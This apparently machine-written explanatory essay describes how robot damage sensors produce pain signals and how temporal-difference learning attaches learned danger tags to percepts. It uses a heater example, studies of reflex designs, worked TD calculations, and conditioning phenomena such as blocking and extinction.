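# How pain and damage sensors can teach a robot what is good and bad

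## What a robot must learn about good and bad

Some robots carry sensors that detect damage to their own bodies, or contact hard or hot enough to cause it. Engineers mostly use these sensors to trigger reflexes, such as pulling back an arm, reversing the wheels or stopping the motors. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have added a learning rule that takes a built-in signal of good or bad and assigns the same value to whatever the robot saw or heard just before it. A robot with a damage sensor and such a rule can learn to avoid things its designer never thought of.

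A robot must learn what is good and bad because ordinary sensors don't indicate it. A camera produces a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Software can turn the grid into a percept, the robot's interpretation of its sensor data at a given moment, such as "orange light ahead". That percept doesn't include whether orange light is good or bad. Even a system that labels pictures of heaters "dangerous" has taken the label from people, who were thinking of the danger to human skin rather than to a robot's plastic bumper.

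A designer could try to list by hand what a robot should avoid, such as heaters, stairs and the dog, but the list would have no natural end, and the robot's body changes over time. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) point out that ageing or injury may call for a new way of walking, and that escaping serious danger may require tolerating some pain. They argue that nobody can decide in advance how and when behaviour should change. Pure trial and error is also a problem, because a robot has only one body. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) observes that a robot cannot find out by experiment how fast its body wears, because every informative trial causes some of the wear that the knowledge was supposed to prevent.

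The proposed compromise is for the designer to build in a few evaluations, tie them to sensors that detect actual or impending damage, and let the robot learn the rest from experience. An evaluation that the designer fixes before the robot starts to learn is called a built-in signal. The idea of protecting robots by giving them pain predates the engineering work and appears in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* The robots in the play feel almost no bodily pain and so fail to protect themselves, and Dr. Gall adds pain sensitivity as the remedy (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026, *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*).

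### A robot, a room and a heater

A small wheeled robot, for example, might have a camera, a microphone, a skin that measures force, and a temperature sensor. It drives around a room that contains an electric heater. When the heater comes on, it first hums. A little later its bars glow orange, and from then on they burn whatever touches them.

On the first day, the robot has no evaluation of the heater's hum or orange glow, so it rolls toward the heater as readily as toward the wall. But the designer has programmed it to evaluate any temperature reading above a certain limit as bad. When the robot touches the bars, the reading passes the limit and the built-in signal comes on. The learning rule then changes what the robot stores about the percepts that came just before. After a few burns, "orange light ahead" has an evaluative tag, a learned mark for how good or bad the thing it indicates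 is for the robot, and the robot turns away while the heater is still two metres off. The hum may later acquire a tag too. The designer wrote nothing about heaters, and the same program in a kitchen would learn about something else.

*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman (2007), describes a machine much like this one. Darwin VII was a mobile robot with a camera, two microphones and a gripper that measured how well steel blocks conducted electricity. High conductance counted as a good taste and low conductance as a bad one, and Edelman called the part of the simulated brain that signalled good or bad its value system. Striped blocks tasted good and blocks with blobs tasted bad. At first only the taste made the robot approach or retreat, but after about ten encounters the sight of the pattern was enough. The trained robot gripped the striped blocks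 and backed away from the others more than 90% of the time, and it could relearn after the experimenters swapped the pairing. However, badly conducting blocks did Darwin VII no harm, and they tasted bad only because Edelman's team had decided that low conductance should count as bad.

Maass measured how much learning adds to sensing by simulating 2,000 floor layers' knees, each of which wore out at its own hidden rate. Without a damage signal, working life ended at an average age of 55.2. A signal that the simulated worker forgot after each day added about a year, while adding a lasting memory of which tasks had hurt raised the average to 59.6. The memory marked tasks, not sights or sounds, and it did not always help. In a simulated care robot, the signal lengthened service from 51 months to 323, but adding the memory shortened it by 34 months.

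### Damage, nociception, pain, punishment and learned value

In everyday speech, "pain" covers most of what happens when the robot encounters the heater. At least five different things happen, and each can occur without some of the others.

*Damage* is a physical change that leaves the body less able to work, such as a melted bumper. It can go undetected. Brain tissue has no damage receptors, so a stroke can destroy a large region of cortex without pain. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) collects this and other clinical cases. The robot's equivalent of a painless stroke would be a crack in an axle with no sensor nearby.

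*Nociception* is the detection and signalling of actual or likely damage. Animals do it with specialised nerve endings. The heater robot does it with a temperature sensor and a few lines of code that compare the reading with a limit. The resulting number is the robot's pain signal, though the name does not imply feeling. Babayeva and colleagues, whose robot arm turns pressure on its skin into a number between 0 and 1, use the term "artificial nociception" and set subjective pain aside. The value of nociception is clearest in people who lack it. Balduzzi cites children born without it, who injure themselves badly but feel no pain. Maass cites Charcot arthropathy, a joint disease in which patients without sensation keep loading a joint that other people would protect.

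In its revised 2020 definition, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes *pain* as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The notes to the definition add that pain and nociception are different phenomena and that pain cannot be inferred from the activity of sensory neurons alone. Either can occur without the other. An amputee can feel severe pain in a limb that no longer exists, and a patient under general anaesthesia feels nothing even though the nociceptors still fire. Patients with asymbolia sense pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Because IASP's definition makes unpleasantness part of pain, it is not obvious that these patients are in pain at all.

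The IASP definition remains in dispute. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that it requires a link to tissue damage yet allows cases without one. They would rather tie pain to nociception. Under the IASP definition, a temperature reading above the heater robot's limit is not pain, however quickly the wheels reverse. Whether any robot could feel pain is a separate question.

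*Punishment*, in machine learning, is a negative number that a learning rule treats as bad without having learned to. A delivery robot that loses a point for every minute of delay receives punishment without nociception. If the heater robot's temperature sensor triggered a reversing reflex but no learning, the robot would have nociception without punishment. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues complain that robot designers usually pick punishments with little or no relation to the limits of the robot's own body. They compared the two kinds of signal in neural networks that learned to move a robot's limb to a target by controlling its joints. Networks that received the damage signal as an extra input reached the target more accurately and with less nociception on the way. Punishment as designers typically use it seemed to make every measure worse. One task is too little evidence for a general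 rule, but it shows that a damage signal and a punishment are not interchangeable.

*Learned value* is a prediction of future reward or punishment that a robot attaches to a percept or an action through experience. When the robot turns away from the glow at two metres, its temperature sensor reads normal and it is receiving no punishment. It turns away because it predicts punishment if it gets closer. This prediction can be wrong, and the robot might also turn away from a harmless orange lamp.

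### Reinforcement learning and conditioning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a numerical signal, positive for reward and negative for punishment, without anyone showing it the right action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the problem with a robot that receives rewards and punishments and has to work out from them how to act. The program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward in the long run. Reward is immediate, so touching a heater's glowing bars might give −1 at once. The value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from then on, which it has to estimate. Rolling toward the bars from half a metre away brings no punishment yet, but being there has a low value because a burn usually follows.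 The program chooses actions by value, but there would be no values without rewards to predict. The theory treats the source of reward as part of the learner's environment, which includes even the robot's own bumper and thermometer. The program also has to try actions whose outcomes it doesn't know, which is harmless in a board game but can damage a robot next to a heater.

Conditioning is the older idea and comes from the study of animals. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food, and after a sound had regularly come before the food, they salivated at the sound too. A neutral event can gain some of the effect of an event that matters without any learning, such as food or a burn, by coming before it. If the sound keeps coming without the food, the response fades, which psychologists call extinction. This is classical conditioning, in which the animal learns that one event predicts another. In instrumental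 conditioning, it learns from the results of its own actions, as a rat does when pressing a lever delivers food. The heater robot needs both, because it has to learn that the glow predicts a burn and that turning away prevents one. Edelman, speaking on Web of Stories, an archive of spoken recollections, said that his robots "will do just what Pavlov did with his dog". In second-order conditioning, a cue gains its effect from another learned cue. The hum could become a warning in this way because it precedes the glow, even if the robot never touches the bars again.

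### What makes an evaluation emotional

Writers on such robots often call these evaluations emotional. In this narrow sense, an emotional evaluation is one that changes attention, learning and action. For example, a rating of −0.8 for orange light would qualify if, when the glow appeared at the edge of the image, the camera turned toward it, the wheels slowed, and the robot learned more from the next few seconds than from an ordinary stretch of driving, but not if the rating were only recorded in a log file.

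This usage has a source in psychology. Cañamero (2019), in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, takes it from Nico Frijda, who held that emotions signal which events matter to a system's concerns and reorder its goals when those concerns are threatened. On a purely functional view, a machine that does some of this has emotions in part. But Cañamero also reports that the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous advises against building emotion as a separate module that computes a value on some scale, because one number cannot capture the variety of emotions, their very different durations or their interplay with thought. An evaluative tag is such a number, so it is much better described as an emotional evaluation than as an emotion.

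Much other work on robots and emotion concerns people's emotions or the look of emotion, such as software that reads a face or a mechanical face that smiles. Neither requires the robot to evaluate anything for itself. Babayeva and colleagues found that a robot's movement can look human without being produced the way a human's is. They asked 15 people to compare three ways for a robot arm to withdraw from touch. The participants rated a fixed movement, which was the same wherever they touched the arm, as the most human-like and natural, ahead of a reflex modelled on human withdrawal.

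An emotional evaluation does not imply a feeling either. Maass calls the quantity that his simulated agents remember "felt cost", but adds that "nothing affective is implemented". According to the somatic marker hypothesis in neuroscience, evaluations can also guide people's choices without being felt. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) starts from patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, memory and language were normal, yet they chose ruinous business ventures and unsuitable friends, and they showed little emotion where others would. Damasio proposed that this region stores links between kinds of situation and the bodily states that once went with them. When a similar situation returns, the link revives the bodily state, either in the body itself or only in the brain's representation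 of it, and the revived state marks an option as good or bad. This marker reduces the number of options before reasoning begins and strengthens attention, and the person may be unaware of it. Evaluative tags in robots are derived from this idea and from Edelman's value systems.

The human evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis is weaker than its fame suggests. Most of it comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, which Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) reviewed in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. Two decks pay $100 a card, but penalties leave the player $250 down over every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 up over every ten. Healthy players gradually come to favor the $50 decks, and electrodes on their skin pick up a stronger response just before they draw from a $100 deck. The patients keep choosing the $100 decks and show no such response. Dunn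 and colleagues objected that players can work out the payoffs consciously, that the skin responses can be interpreted in several ways, and that few experiments show feedback from the body causing the better choices. They judged that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable, so it cannot be taken as proof that brains already work this way. Evaluative tags could still help a robot even if the hypothesis is wrong, and an engineer can test this by comparing how often the robot gets burned with the tags on and off.

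## How damage sensors produce a pain signal

### What a robot can sense

The heater robot gets its pain signal by comparing one temperature with one limit. Real robots can use more kinds of sensors. Pressure pads on the outside detect contact. Thermometers detect heat, as do thermoelectric plates, which generate a voltage when one face is hotter than the other. Motor current shows how hard a motor is working and rises steeply when something blocks the arm. Encoders measure joint angles, which show when a joint is close to its mechanical stop. Accelerometers and torque sensors detect impacts, and a conducting film in the skin stops conducting when something cuts it.

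Of these, only the cut film is direct evidence that damage has already happened. The others measure conditions in which damage is likely. A gripper at 80 °C may still be undamaged, and a blocked motor usually survives for a few seconds before its windings overheat, so the robot has time to pull away. Once the film is cut, it is too late to pull away, but the robot can still avoid using the broken part or call for a repair.

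*Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization*, a paper on electronic skin, divides the human response to injury into three stages. Before an injury, pressure sensors in the skin warn of excessive pressure. When the injury happens, nociceptors respond and the body pulls away. Afterwards, the nervous system lowers its pressure threshold, so lighter contact triggers a response. Babayeva and colleagues note that nociceptors can also trigger withdrawal before any tissue damage occurs, so the division oversimplifies human biology, but it is a useful list of what an engineer might want to build.

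### What makes a sensor a nociceptor

An ordinary pressure sensor gives a reading for every contact it can detect, but a biological nociceptor fires only when the stimulus passes a threshold. Its electrical pulses are all the same size, and they come faster as the stimulus gets stronger. Duration also matters, because a moderate stimulus can become harmful if it lasts long enough. Most other senses adapt, which is why people stop noticing a watch strap, but a nociceptor does not adapt to a harmful stimulus. After an injury it becomes more sensitive, which physiologists call sensitisation. Things that were harmless then begin to hurt (allodynia), and things that already hurt do so more (hyperalgesia).

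A programmer could write all of this in software. *An artificial nociceptor based on a diffusive memristor* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a single electronic component that does it instead, a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages recently applied to it. This one has a ten-nanometre film of silicon oxide containing silver, between two platinum electrodes. A high enough voltage draws the silver into a thread that bridges the film, and current flows. When the voltage stops, the thread breaks up and the component blocks current again.

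The team applied voltage pulses as stand-ins for harmful stimuli. One-millisecond pulses produced no output below 0.6 volts, and between 0.6 and 1 volt, stronger pulses produced more current. Much shorter pulses had to be repeated before the component switched on, which took 1.9 milliseconds at 0.6 volts but only 0.8 milliseconds at 1 volt. Once it was on, further pulses kept the current at the same level, which is the equivalent of not adapting. The component also stayed more sensitive for a moment after it had switched on. A 0.4-volt pulse, normally too weak to have any effect, produced current if it came one millisecond after a stronger pulse, but not ten milliseconds after.

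To imitate injury, the team applied 2 or 3 volts to the component. Some silver stayed behind in the film, so the component then switched on at a lower voltage and passed more current. It recovered on its own over time, or faster under a reversed voltage. At 4.5 volts the silver thread could become permanent, and the pain signal would then no longer switch off. The "injury" in these tests was to the component itself. If a robot carried such components, an overloaded one would become more sensitive even if the bumper underneath was intact, and a cracked bumper would not become more sensitive unless its own sensor had been overloaded.

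The same component can also respond to heat. When Yoon and colleagues wired it to a thermoelectric plate and held the plate against a hot surface, the component gave no signal at 40 °C and a clear one at 50 °C and above. Hotter surfaces produced a stronger signal sooner.

### Kuehn and Haddadin's nervous system for a robot arm

A robot has to decide how bad a nociceptor's signal is and what to do about it. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) worked out the whole path from contact to movement in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. They observed that engineers had done much more to protect people from robots than to protect robots from damage. They used "robot pain" to mean the interpretation of nociceptive signals in context, and left aside the emotional experience of pain.

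Their design starts with a skin that exists only in software. It is 20 mm thick and has three layers, of 2, 4 and 14 mm, in roughly the proportions of human skin. Simulated neurons fill it at about ten per cubic centimetre, slightly more densely in the deeper layers. A neuron is idle until something presses on it. It then fires for a fixed time, rests for a fixed time however hard the pressure, and fires again if the pressure is still there. Every spike is the same size, so the strength of a contact has to show in how many neurons are active. When a ball of radius R sinks to a depth d in the top layer, that number is

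N = ρ × πd(2Rd − d²)

where ρ is the number of neurons per unit of volume. The rest of the formula is the volume of a cylinder as deep as the dent and as wide as the area of contact. For a ball with a radius of 10 cm, this gives about 6 neurons at a depth of 1 mm and about 25 at 2 mm. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the signal.

Kuehn and Haddadin derive three more signals from the same simulated contact. The rate at which N changes represents the speed of the blow. A count that reaches about twice as deep as the dent represents stress, because pressure spreads into the material underneath. The third signal represents repetition, which also affects pain in humans. It grows with each new contact and decays between contacts.

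The stress signal determines which of four classes the contact belongs to: no pain, or light, moderate or severe pain. The arm's controller makes the arm behave as if a spring were holding it at a target position, and the class determines how the spring changes:

- With no pain, the arm treats the contact as a disturbance, compensates for it and carries on with its task.
- In light pain, it retreats smoothly until the contact ends and then returns.
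- In moderate pain, it retreats faster and further, and takes longer to come back.
- In severe pain, when the robot may already have suffered damage, it abandons the task. The motors support the arm's weight and damp its motion but do nothing else, so the arm yields to any push. It stays like this until a person intervenes.

Within the light and moderate classes, the reflex also varies with the contact. Higher stress moves the target further away, repeated contacts stiffen the spring, and a deep or fast blow adds an extra push. Going passive in severe pain can limit further harm, since a quick movement by a damaged arm could make the damage worse.

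For the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin used a KUKA LWR4+, a lightweight industrial arm, with a BioTac touch sensor at its tip. A person pressed the sensor with a finger, and the arm showed the reflex for each class. A separate reflex handled heat. When the sensor lightly touched a plastic cup of boiled water, the arm turned every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds. The sensor's ordinary pressure readings replaced the simulated spikes, so the test covered the classes and reflexes but not the three-layer skin. It was also only a demonstration and did not compare how much damage the arm would take with and without its reflexes.

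### A skin that reports its own wounds

In this design, one controller interprets every contact. This becomes harder as the skin gets larger, because every sensor must send its data to that controller. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* (2020) lists the drawbacks as wiring, delay and poor fault tolerance. It describes an alternative that processes signals in the skin itself, where artificial nociceptors trigger an escape reflex in a robot arm.

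A team led by Xinge Yu at City University of Hong Kong took a similar approach with a skin for humanoid robots, described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025. The skin is neuromorphic, meaning its circuits imitate the way nerves signal. According to *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Yu's group, the skin can detect differences in force of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. It turns pressure into trains of pulses and merges the signals from many sensors into a single channel, which reduces the data while keeping the important part. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* adds that the pulses come faster as the pressure rises.

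Ordinary touch signals go to the robot's central processor, but pain signals bypass it. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a reflex that responds to intense or persistent pressure without any central processing. Notebookcheck's *Robotic skin design lets robots feel pain and trigger reflex actions* reports that pressure above a preset threshold produces a high-voltage signal that goes straight to the motors. The human withdrawal reflex similarly runs through the spinal cord, so the hand moves without needing a signal from the brain. The robot's central processor cannot first check whether withdrawing is a good idea, so a robot holding a cup of tea may drop it on someone who squeezes its hand hard.

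The Hong Kong skin can also detect when a sensor has stopped working. If a pressure sensor sends a signal only on contact, the robot cannot distinguish a sensor that nothing is touching from one whose wire has been cut. Each sensor in the Hong Kong skin therefore sends a regular status pulse even when nothing is happening, every 75 to 150 seconds according to Whalen, a science writer for The Debrief. If a pulse fails to arrive, the robot can infer damage at that spot, and someone can replace the patch, which attaches by magnets. The method is slow, because up to two and a half minutes may pass between a cut and the next scheduled pulse.

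Whalen also reports that several simultaneous contacts can confuse the system. TechSpot points out a more basic limit, which is that the skin senses pressure but not heat. If the heater robot wore this skin, it could rest lightly against the glowing bars without any reflex. The first sign of trouble would probably be a missing pulse from a melted patch.

### Three ways to pull an arm away

A robot with a pain signal can withdraw from a contact in many ways. In a study published in July 2026, Babayeva and colleagues compared three of them on a six-jointed industrial arm. They covered the arm with ten air-filled pads, each with a pressure sensor inside. Each pad sends about 25 readings a second, which show that something has touched it and how much the air pressure inside has changed, but not where on the pad the contact was.

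The pain signal depends on the change in pressure, measured in hectopascals (hPa). Below 6 hPa it is zero and the arm carries on. Between 6 and 12 hPa it rises along an S-shaped curve to 0.35, and between 12 and 20 hPa it rises along another to 1, where it stays at higher pressures. A touch of 9 hPa, halfway through the lower range, gives 0.175, and one of 16 hPa gives 0.675. The value of 0.35 comes from an earlier experiment on human withdrawal. A stimulus at three times a person's pain threshold bent the elbow by about 2.3 degrees, roughly 35% of the 6.5 degrees or so produced at four times the threshold. The team found the pressure limits by trial, and the limits apply only to that robot and that skin.

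The fixed movement, or uniform reflex, used the pain signal only as a trigger. Any touch above 6 hPa turned the first four joints by the same angles. In the reflex modelled on humans, the location of the touch determined which joints moved, and the pain signal determined how far. A touch near the wrist, for example, bent mainly the wrist and elbow. The third, purely geometric reflex moved the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second, faster when the pain signal was higher.

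Each participant tried all three reflexes, in varying order, by touching whichever pad had turned from blue to red. Participants voted the uniform reflex the most human-like and most natural, but by only one or two votes. More of them also said it felt safest, putting it seven votes ahead of the next reflex. Participants said they quickly learned what the arm would do. They chose the geometric reflex as the most appropriate reaction to touch by one vote, though some found it abrupt.

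In this study, people's sense of safety did not always match their actual safety. In some poses, the uniform and human-like reflexes could swing the touched part of the arm toward the person, because a movement that pulls a human hand back toward the body may not do the same in a robot with different joints. The geometric reflex always moved the touched pad away. The ratings also measure only people's impressions, not how well any of the reflexes protected the arm. With 15 participants, most of them young and well disposed toward robots, small differences in votes mean little.

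### Whose damage does a threshold measure?

Much of the design of these systems comes from the human body. Kuehn and Haddadin took the proportions of their layers from human skin and based the density of their neurons on the human fingertip. Babayeva and colleagues used the bending of human elbows. Yoon and colleagues noted that their heat sensor begins to respond near 45 °C, about the same temperature as human heat nociceptors, but they called the match a coincidence. The sensor's threshold depends on the voltage its thermoelectric plate produces and on the amount of silver in its memristor, so changing the amount of silver would shift the threshold.

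A steel gripper can indefinitely tolerate temperatures at which human skin starts to burn, while a battery may age faster at a temperature that a person finds warm. A threshold of 45 °C, based on human skin, would therefore make the robot withdraw the gripper unnecessarily and might leave the battery unprotected.

Human pain thresholds are still useful for protecting people, because when a robot arm and a person collide, each presses on the other with the same force. Kuehn and Haddadin expected better robot reflexes to improve human safety as well. But a signal based on human thresholds concerns the person's body, so calling it the robot's pain is misleading. The designer should keep the limit that protects the person separate from the one that protects the robot, since an arm that can withstand 500 newtons may need to stop at a small fraction of that next to a child.

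The sensor's own electronics can also set the pain threshold. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (2026) describes a device for artificial limbs in which pain begins at a pressure of 12.8 kilopascals. At that pressure, the current in the device's transistor passes 3.5 microamperes and starts to fade slowly after a stimulus instead of stopping at once. This change in the current makes a convenient threshold, but it has no known connection to the pressure at which an artificial hand breaks.

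To measure the robot's own damage, a manufacturer would have to load spare parts until they failed and set each threshold somewhat below the point of failure. The gripper, the battery and the camera would each need a different threshold, and the thresholds would change as the parts aged. Maass's objection to learning by trial applies less to a factory than to a single robot, since a factory can sacrifice a few copies. Another option is anomaly detection, which looks for readings that are unusual for the particular skin. *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* (2026) uses this method to tell touch, pain and damage apart. The method needs no human scale, but an unusual reading can be harmless, and a load that wears a joint down a little each day will come to look normal.

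### False alarms and missed damage

Even a well-placed threshold will produce errors, because sensors are imprecise. Babayeva and colleagues found that the same touch could produce different pain signals on their robot arm, depending on the area of contact, the location on the pad and the robot's speed.

Suppose the heater robot's bumper cracks under a force of 40 newtons and its force sensor is accurate to within 10 newtons. If the designer sets the threshold at 30, the robot will react to every blow that could crack the bumper, but it will also sometimes recoil from blows of only 20 newtons, such as a nudge from the dog. If the designer raises the threshold to 50, the false alarms stop, but a blow of nearly 60 newtons may crack the bumper without setting off any reaction. No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed damage. The best one depends on how much harm each error does, so a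 robot with an expensive bumper and plenty of time should have a lower threshold than one that is carrying hot soup. Sensitisation automatically lowers the threshold after a heavy blow. This makes sense because a weakened bumper may crack more easily, and protecting it is worth a few extra false alarms.

Moving the threshold does not help with damage that no sensor covers, such as the cracked axle. It may also fail to prevent false alarms from a faulty sensor. A loose wire in the temperature sensor might give a reading of 200 °C in a cool room, and the robot would keep backing away even though nothing is hot. Whether such a signal still means "damage" is a question about the grounding of values. In practice, a second sensor helps with both problems. A motor current too high for level ground could reveal the damaged axle, and another thermometer would show that the 200 °C reading is wrong.

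A reflex leaves nothing behind once the movement is over, so a false alarm only interrupts the task, and the robot learns nothing from a justified one. Kuehn and Haddadin set the thresholds and reflexes by hand, despite the word "teach" in their title, and nothing in their controller connects the pain with what came before it. Their arm pulled back from the cup of hot water and waited four seconds, but it would have touched the cup again if its task had led back past it. Sensitisation makes the robot react sooner the next time something touches the overloaded spot, but the trace it leaves there contains no information about cups, steam or an orange glow. With reflexes alone, the heater robot would have to touch the hot bars every time before it turned away.

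## How a pain signal becomes a learned tag on a percept

To turn away in time, the heater robot has to remember which percepts came before earlier burns. It can store a number for each percept, raising it when harm follows and lowering it when none does. This works better than marking everything its camera and microphone picked up in the last seconds before each burn as dangerous, which would soon include the carpet, the wall and the sound of the robot's own wheels. With a number for each percept, the sound of the wheels stays close to zero because it accompanies hours of harmless driving.

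### The temporal-difference rule

We call this number H, for expected harm. H(glow) is the harm the robot should expect from the moment it sees the glow, with harm counting for less the later it comes. H is the evaluative tag. A value of 0 means harmless, and larger values are worse. Every percept starts at 0.

Temporal-difference learning corrects these numbers one step at a time, without waiting for an encounter to end. Whenever one percept gives way to the next, the program computes an error:

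error = h + γ × H(next percept) − H(current percept)

Here h is the pain signal during the step, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later harm count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of the harm. It is better informed than the old one, H(current percept), because the program has now seen one step further. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

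H(current percept) ← H(current percept) + α × error

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

Suppose the heater always hums, then glows, then burns the robot with a pain signal of 0.8. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. The burn ends the encounter, so no percept follows it and the middle term is zero for that step.

In the first encounter, the step from hum to glow is painless and H(glow) is still 0, so the error is 0 and the hum gets no tag. The burn then produces an error of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and H(glow) rises by half of that, to 0.4. In the second encounter, the step from hum to glow is still painless, but the glow now predicts harm. The error is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36, which raises H(hum) to 0.18. The burn then raises H(glow) to 0.6. In the third encounter, the same arithmetic raises H(hum) to 0.36 and H(glow) to 0.7.

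| | H(glow) | H(hum) |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 burn | 0.4 | 0 |
| After 2 burns | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| After 3 burns | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Limit after many burns | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The glow's tag stops rising at 0.8 because the burn is then as bad as predicted, so the error is zero. The hum comes one step earlier, so its tag stops rising at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The learning rate matters more for a robot than for a program that plays board games, because each trial burns the robot. At a learning rate of 0.1, the glow's tag would take 20 burns to reach 0.7. But a high rate gives false signals more weight. If a loose wire produces one false pain signal of 0.8 while the robot is in front of a bookcase, the bookcase gets a tag of 0.4 at a rate of 0.5, but only 0.08 at a rate of 0.1.

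The right discount depends on the length of a step. If the robot's program runs ten steps a second and the hum starts three seconds before the glow, a discount of 0.9 per step leaves the start of the hum with a tag of about 0.03, which is too weak to be useful. The designer would need a discount much closer to 1.

### How the hum becomes a warning

The hum got its first tag in a step that involved no pain. That tag came from the glow's tag, just as the glow's tag had come from the burn. This is called second-order conditioning.

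The effect is easier to see if the hum never comes before a burn. Suppose the robot learned about the glow in a room too noisy for it to hear the hum, so that H(glow) is 0.7 and H(hum) is 0. It then moves to a quiet room where a faulty heater hums and glows but stays cool. The first encounter raises the hum's tag to about 0.32 and, because no burn follows, halves the glow's tag to 0.35. The second encounter leaves the hum's tag unchanged. The third lowers it to 0.24 because the glow's tag is now too low to maintain it. A second-order tag can therefore form without any harm, but it does not last if the first-order tag it depends on fades.

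The rule as given works poorly when there is a gap between one percept and the next. If the hum stops a few seconds before the glow appears, the percept just before the glow is an ordinary quiet room. The rule tags the quiet room, but almost nothing bad happens there, so the tag soon fades and little of it reaches the hum. Programmers usually solve this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent percepts. Each error then corrects the tags on all the percepts in the record, the most recent ones most strongly.

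In *Adaptive Sensor-Driven Neural Control for Learning in Walking Machines*, Manoonpong and Wörgötter start from the example of wild rodents, which learn that a predatory bird's call signals danger when the call coincides with an immediate threat. They set up a neural controller for walking machines to simulate this kind of learning, with a sound as the predator's signal.

### How tags spread, and how the wrong feature gets the blame

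A camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice, so a tag on one exact image would rarely apply again. Programs therefore usually describe each percept by its features and give each feature a weight. H is the sum of the weights of the features present, and the program divides each correction among those weights.

Suppose the robot's software describes the heater as "orange" and "barred". After three burns, each feature has a weight of 0.35, and the two weights add up to the 0.7 in the table. When the robot first sees an orange lamp with a round shade, H is already 0.35, although the robot has never touched a lamp. A grey radiator with bars also gets 0.35. Psychologists call this generalisation. It protects the robot from a second heater of a different colour, but it makes the robot wary of a harmless lamp.

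The robot can learn the difference between the lamp and the heater by driving up to the lamp and not getting hurt. The error is −0.35, so the program lowers the weight of "orange" to about 0.26 and gives "round" a weight of about −0.09. H for the lamp falls to 0.175. But the heater is orange too, so its tag also falls, from 0.7 to 0.61, and only another burn can restore it. If the robot keeps encountering both, the weights settle at about 0.27 for orange, 0.53 for bars and −0.27 for a round shade, but only after several more burns. H is then 0.8 for the heater and 0 for the lamp, with the bars contributing most of the heater's tag.

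Sometimes the robot's experience can't separate the features. If the heater stood on a red rug during every burn, the rug gets as much blame as the glow, and the arithmetic can't correct this because any split of the blame between them predicts the burns equally well. To tell them apart, the robot would have to cross the rug with the heater gone or meet the heater on bare floor. An outside observer may not notice the mistake either. *Conditioning and Concept Formation in Embodied Agents* (Stewart and Wood, 2001) gives the example of a robot that seems to have learned to recognise blue objects but can't detect colour. It has instead learned to respond to objects that stand apart from the others, as the blue ones in its surroundings happen to do.

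A feature that appears after another already predicts the pain may get no weight, even if it is also a useful warning. Suppose the glow already has its full tag of 0.8 when the heater develops a rattle that always accompanies the glow. The burn is no worse than predicted, so the error is zero and the rattle gets no weight. Animals show something similar, which psychologists call blocking. In a thesis experiment by vom Saal (1967), pigeons that had first learned to use the colour of a key as a cue later learned less about the sounds that came with the colours. Blocking keeps a robot from tagging every new feature that accompanies a familiar danger. But if the heater's light fails and the bars still get hot, the robot won't treat the rattle as a warning.

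### Why a robot that avoids the heater forgets it

The rule has a worse problem once the robot has learned to avoid a danger, because each successful escape partly erases the tag that prompted it. Suppose H(glow) has reached 0.8 and the robot turns away as soon as it sees the glow, so it feels no burn. The next percept is an empty stretch of floor with a tag of 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and H(glow) falls to 0.4. After another successful escape, it falls to 0.2.

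If the robot turns away only when H is at least 0.3, it now drives into the heater again. The burn raises H(glow) from 0.2 to 0.5, so the robot turns away at the next encounter. That escape lowers H(glow) to 0.25, so the robot burns itself at the one after that. It keeps burning itself at every second encounter for as long as the heater stands there.

The rule's arithmetic is correct. H(glow) is the harm that follows the glow given how the robot behaves, and that harm is zero if the robot always turns away. But the robot needs to store the harm that *would* follow if it drove on.

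One remedy is to store a number for each combination of percept and action. H(glow, drive on) is 0.8 and H(glow, turn) is 0. When the robot turns, the program corrects only the second number, so the first stays at 0.8 however often the robot escapes. In Q-learning, the most common version, the program assumes that the robot will take the least harmful action at the next percept. The hum then loses its tag, which is reasonable because a robot that can still turn at the glow is in no danger when it hears the hum. But the robot can no longer discover that a heater has been permanently disconnected, and will keep making a detour around it, unless it sometimes tests an old tag at the risk of another burn.

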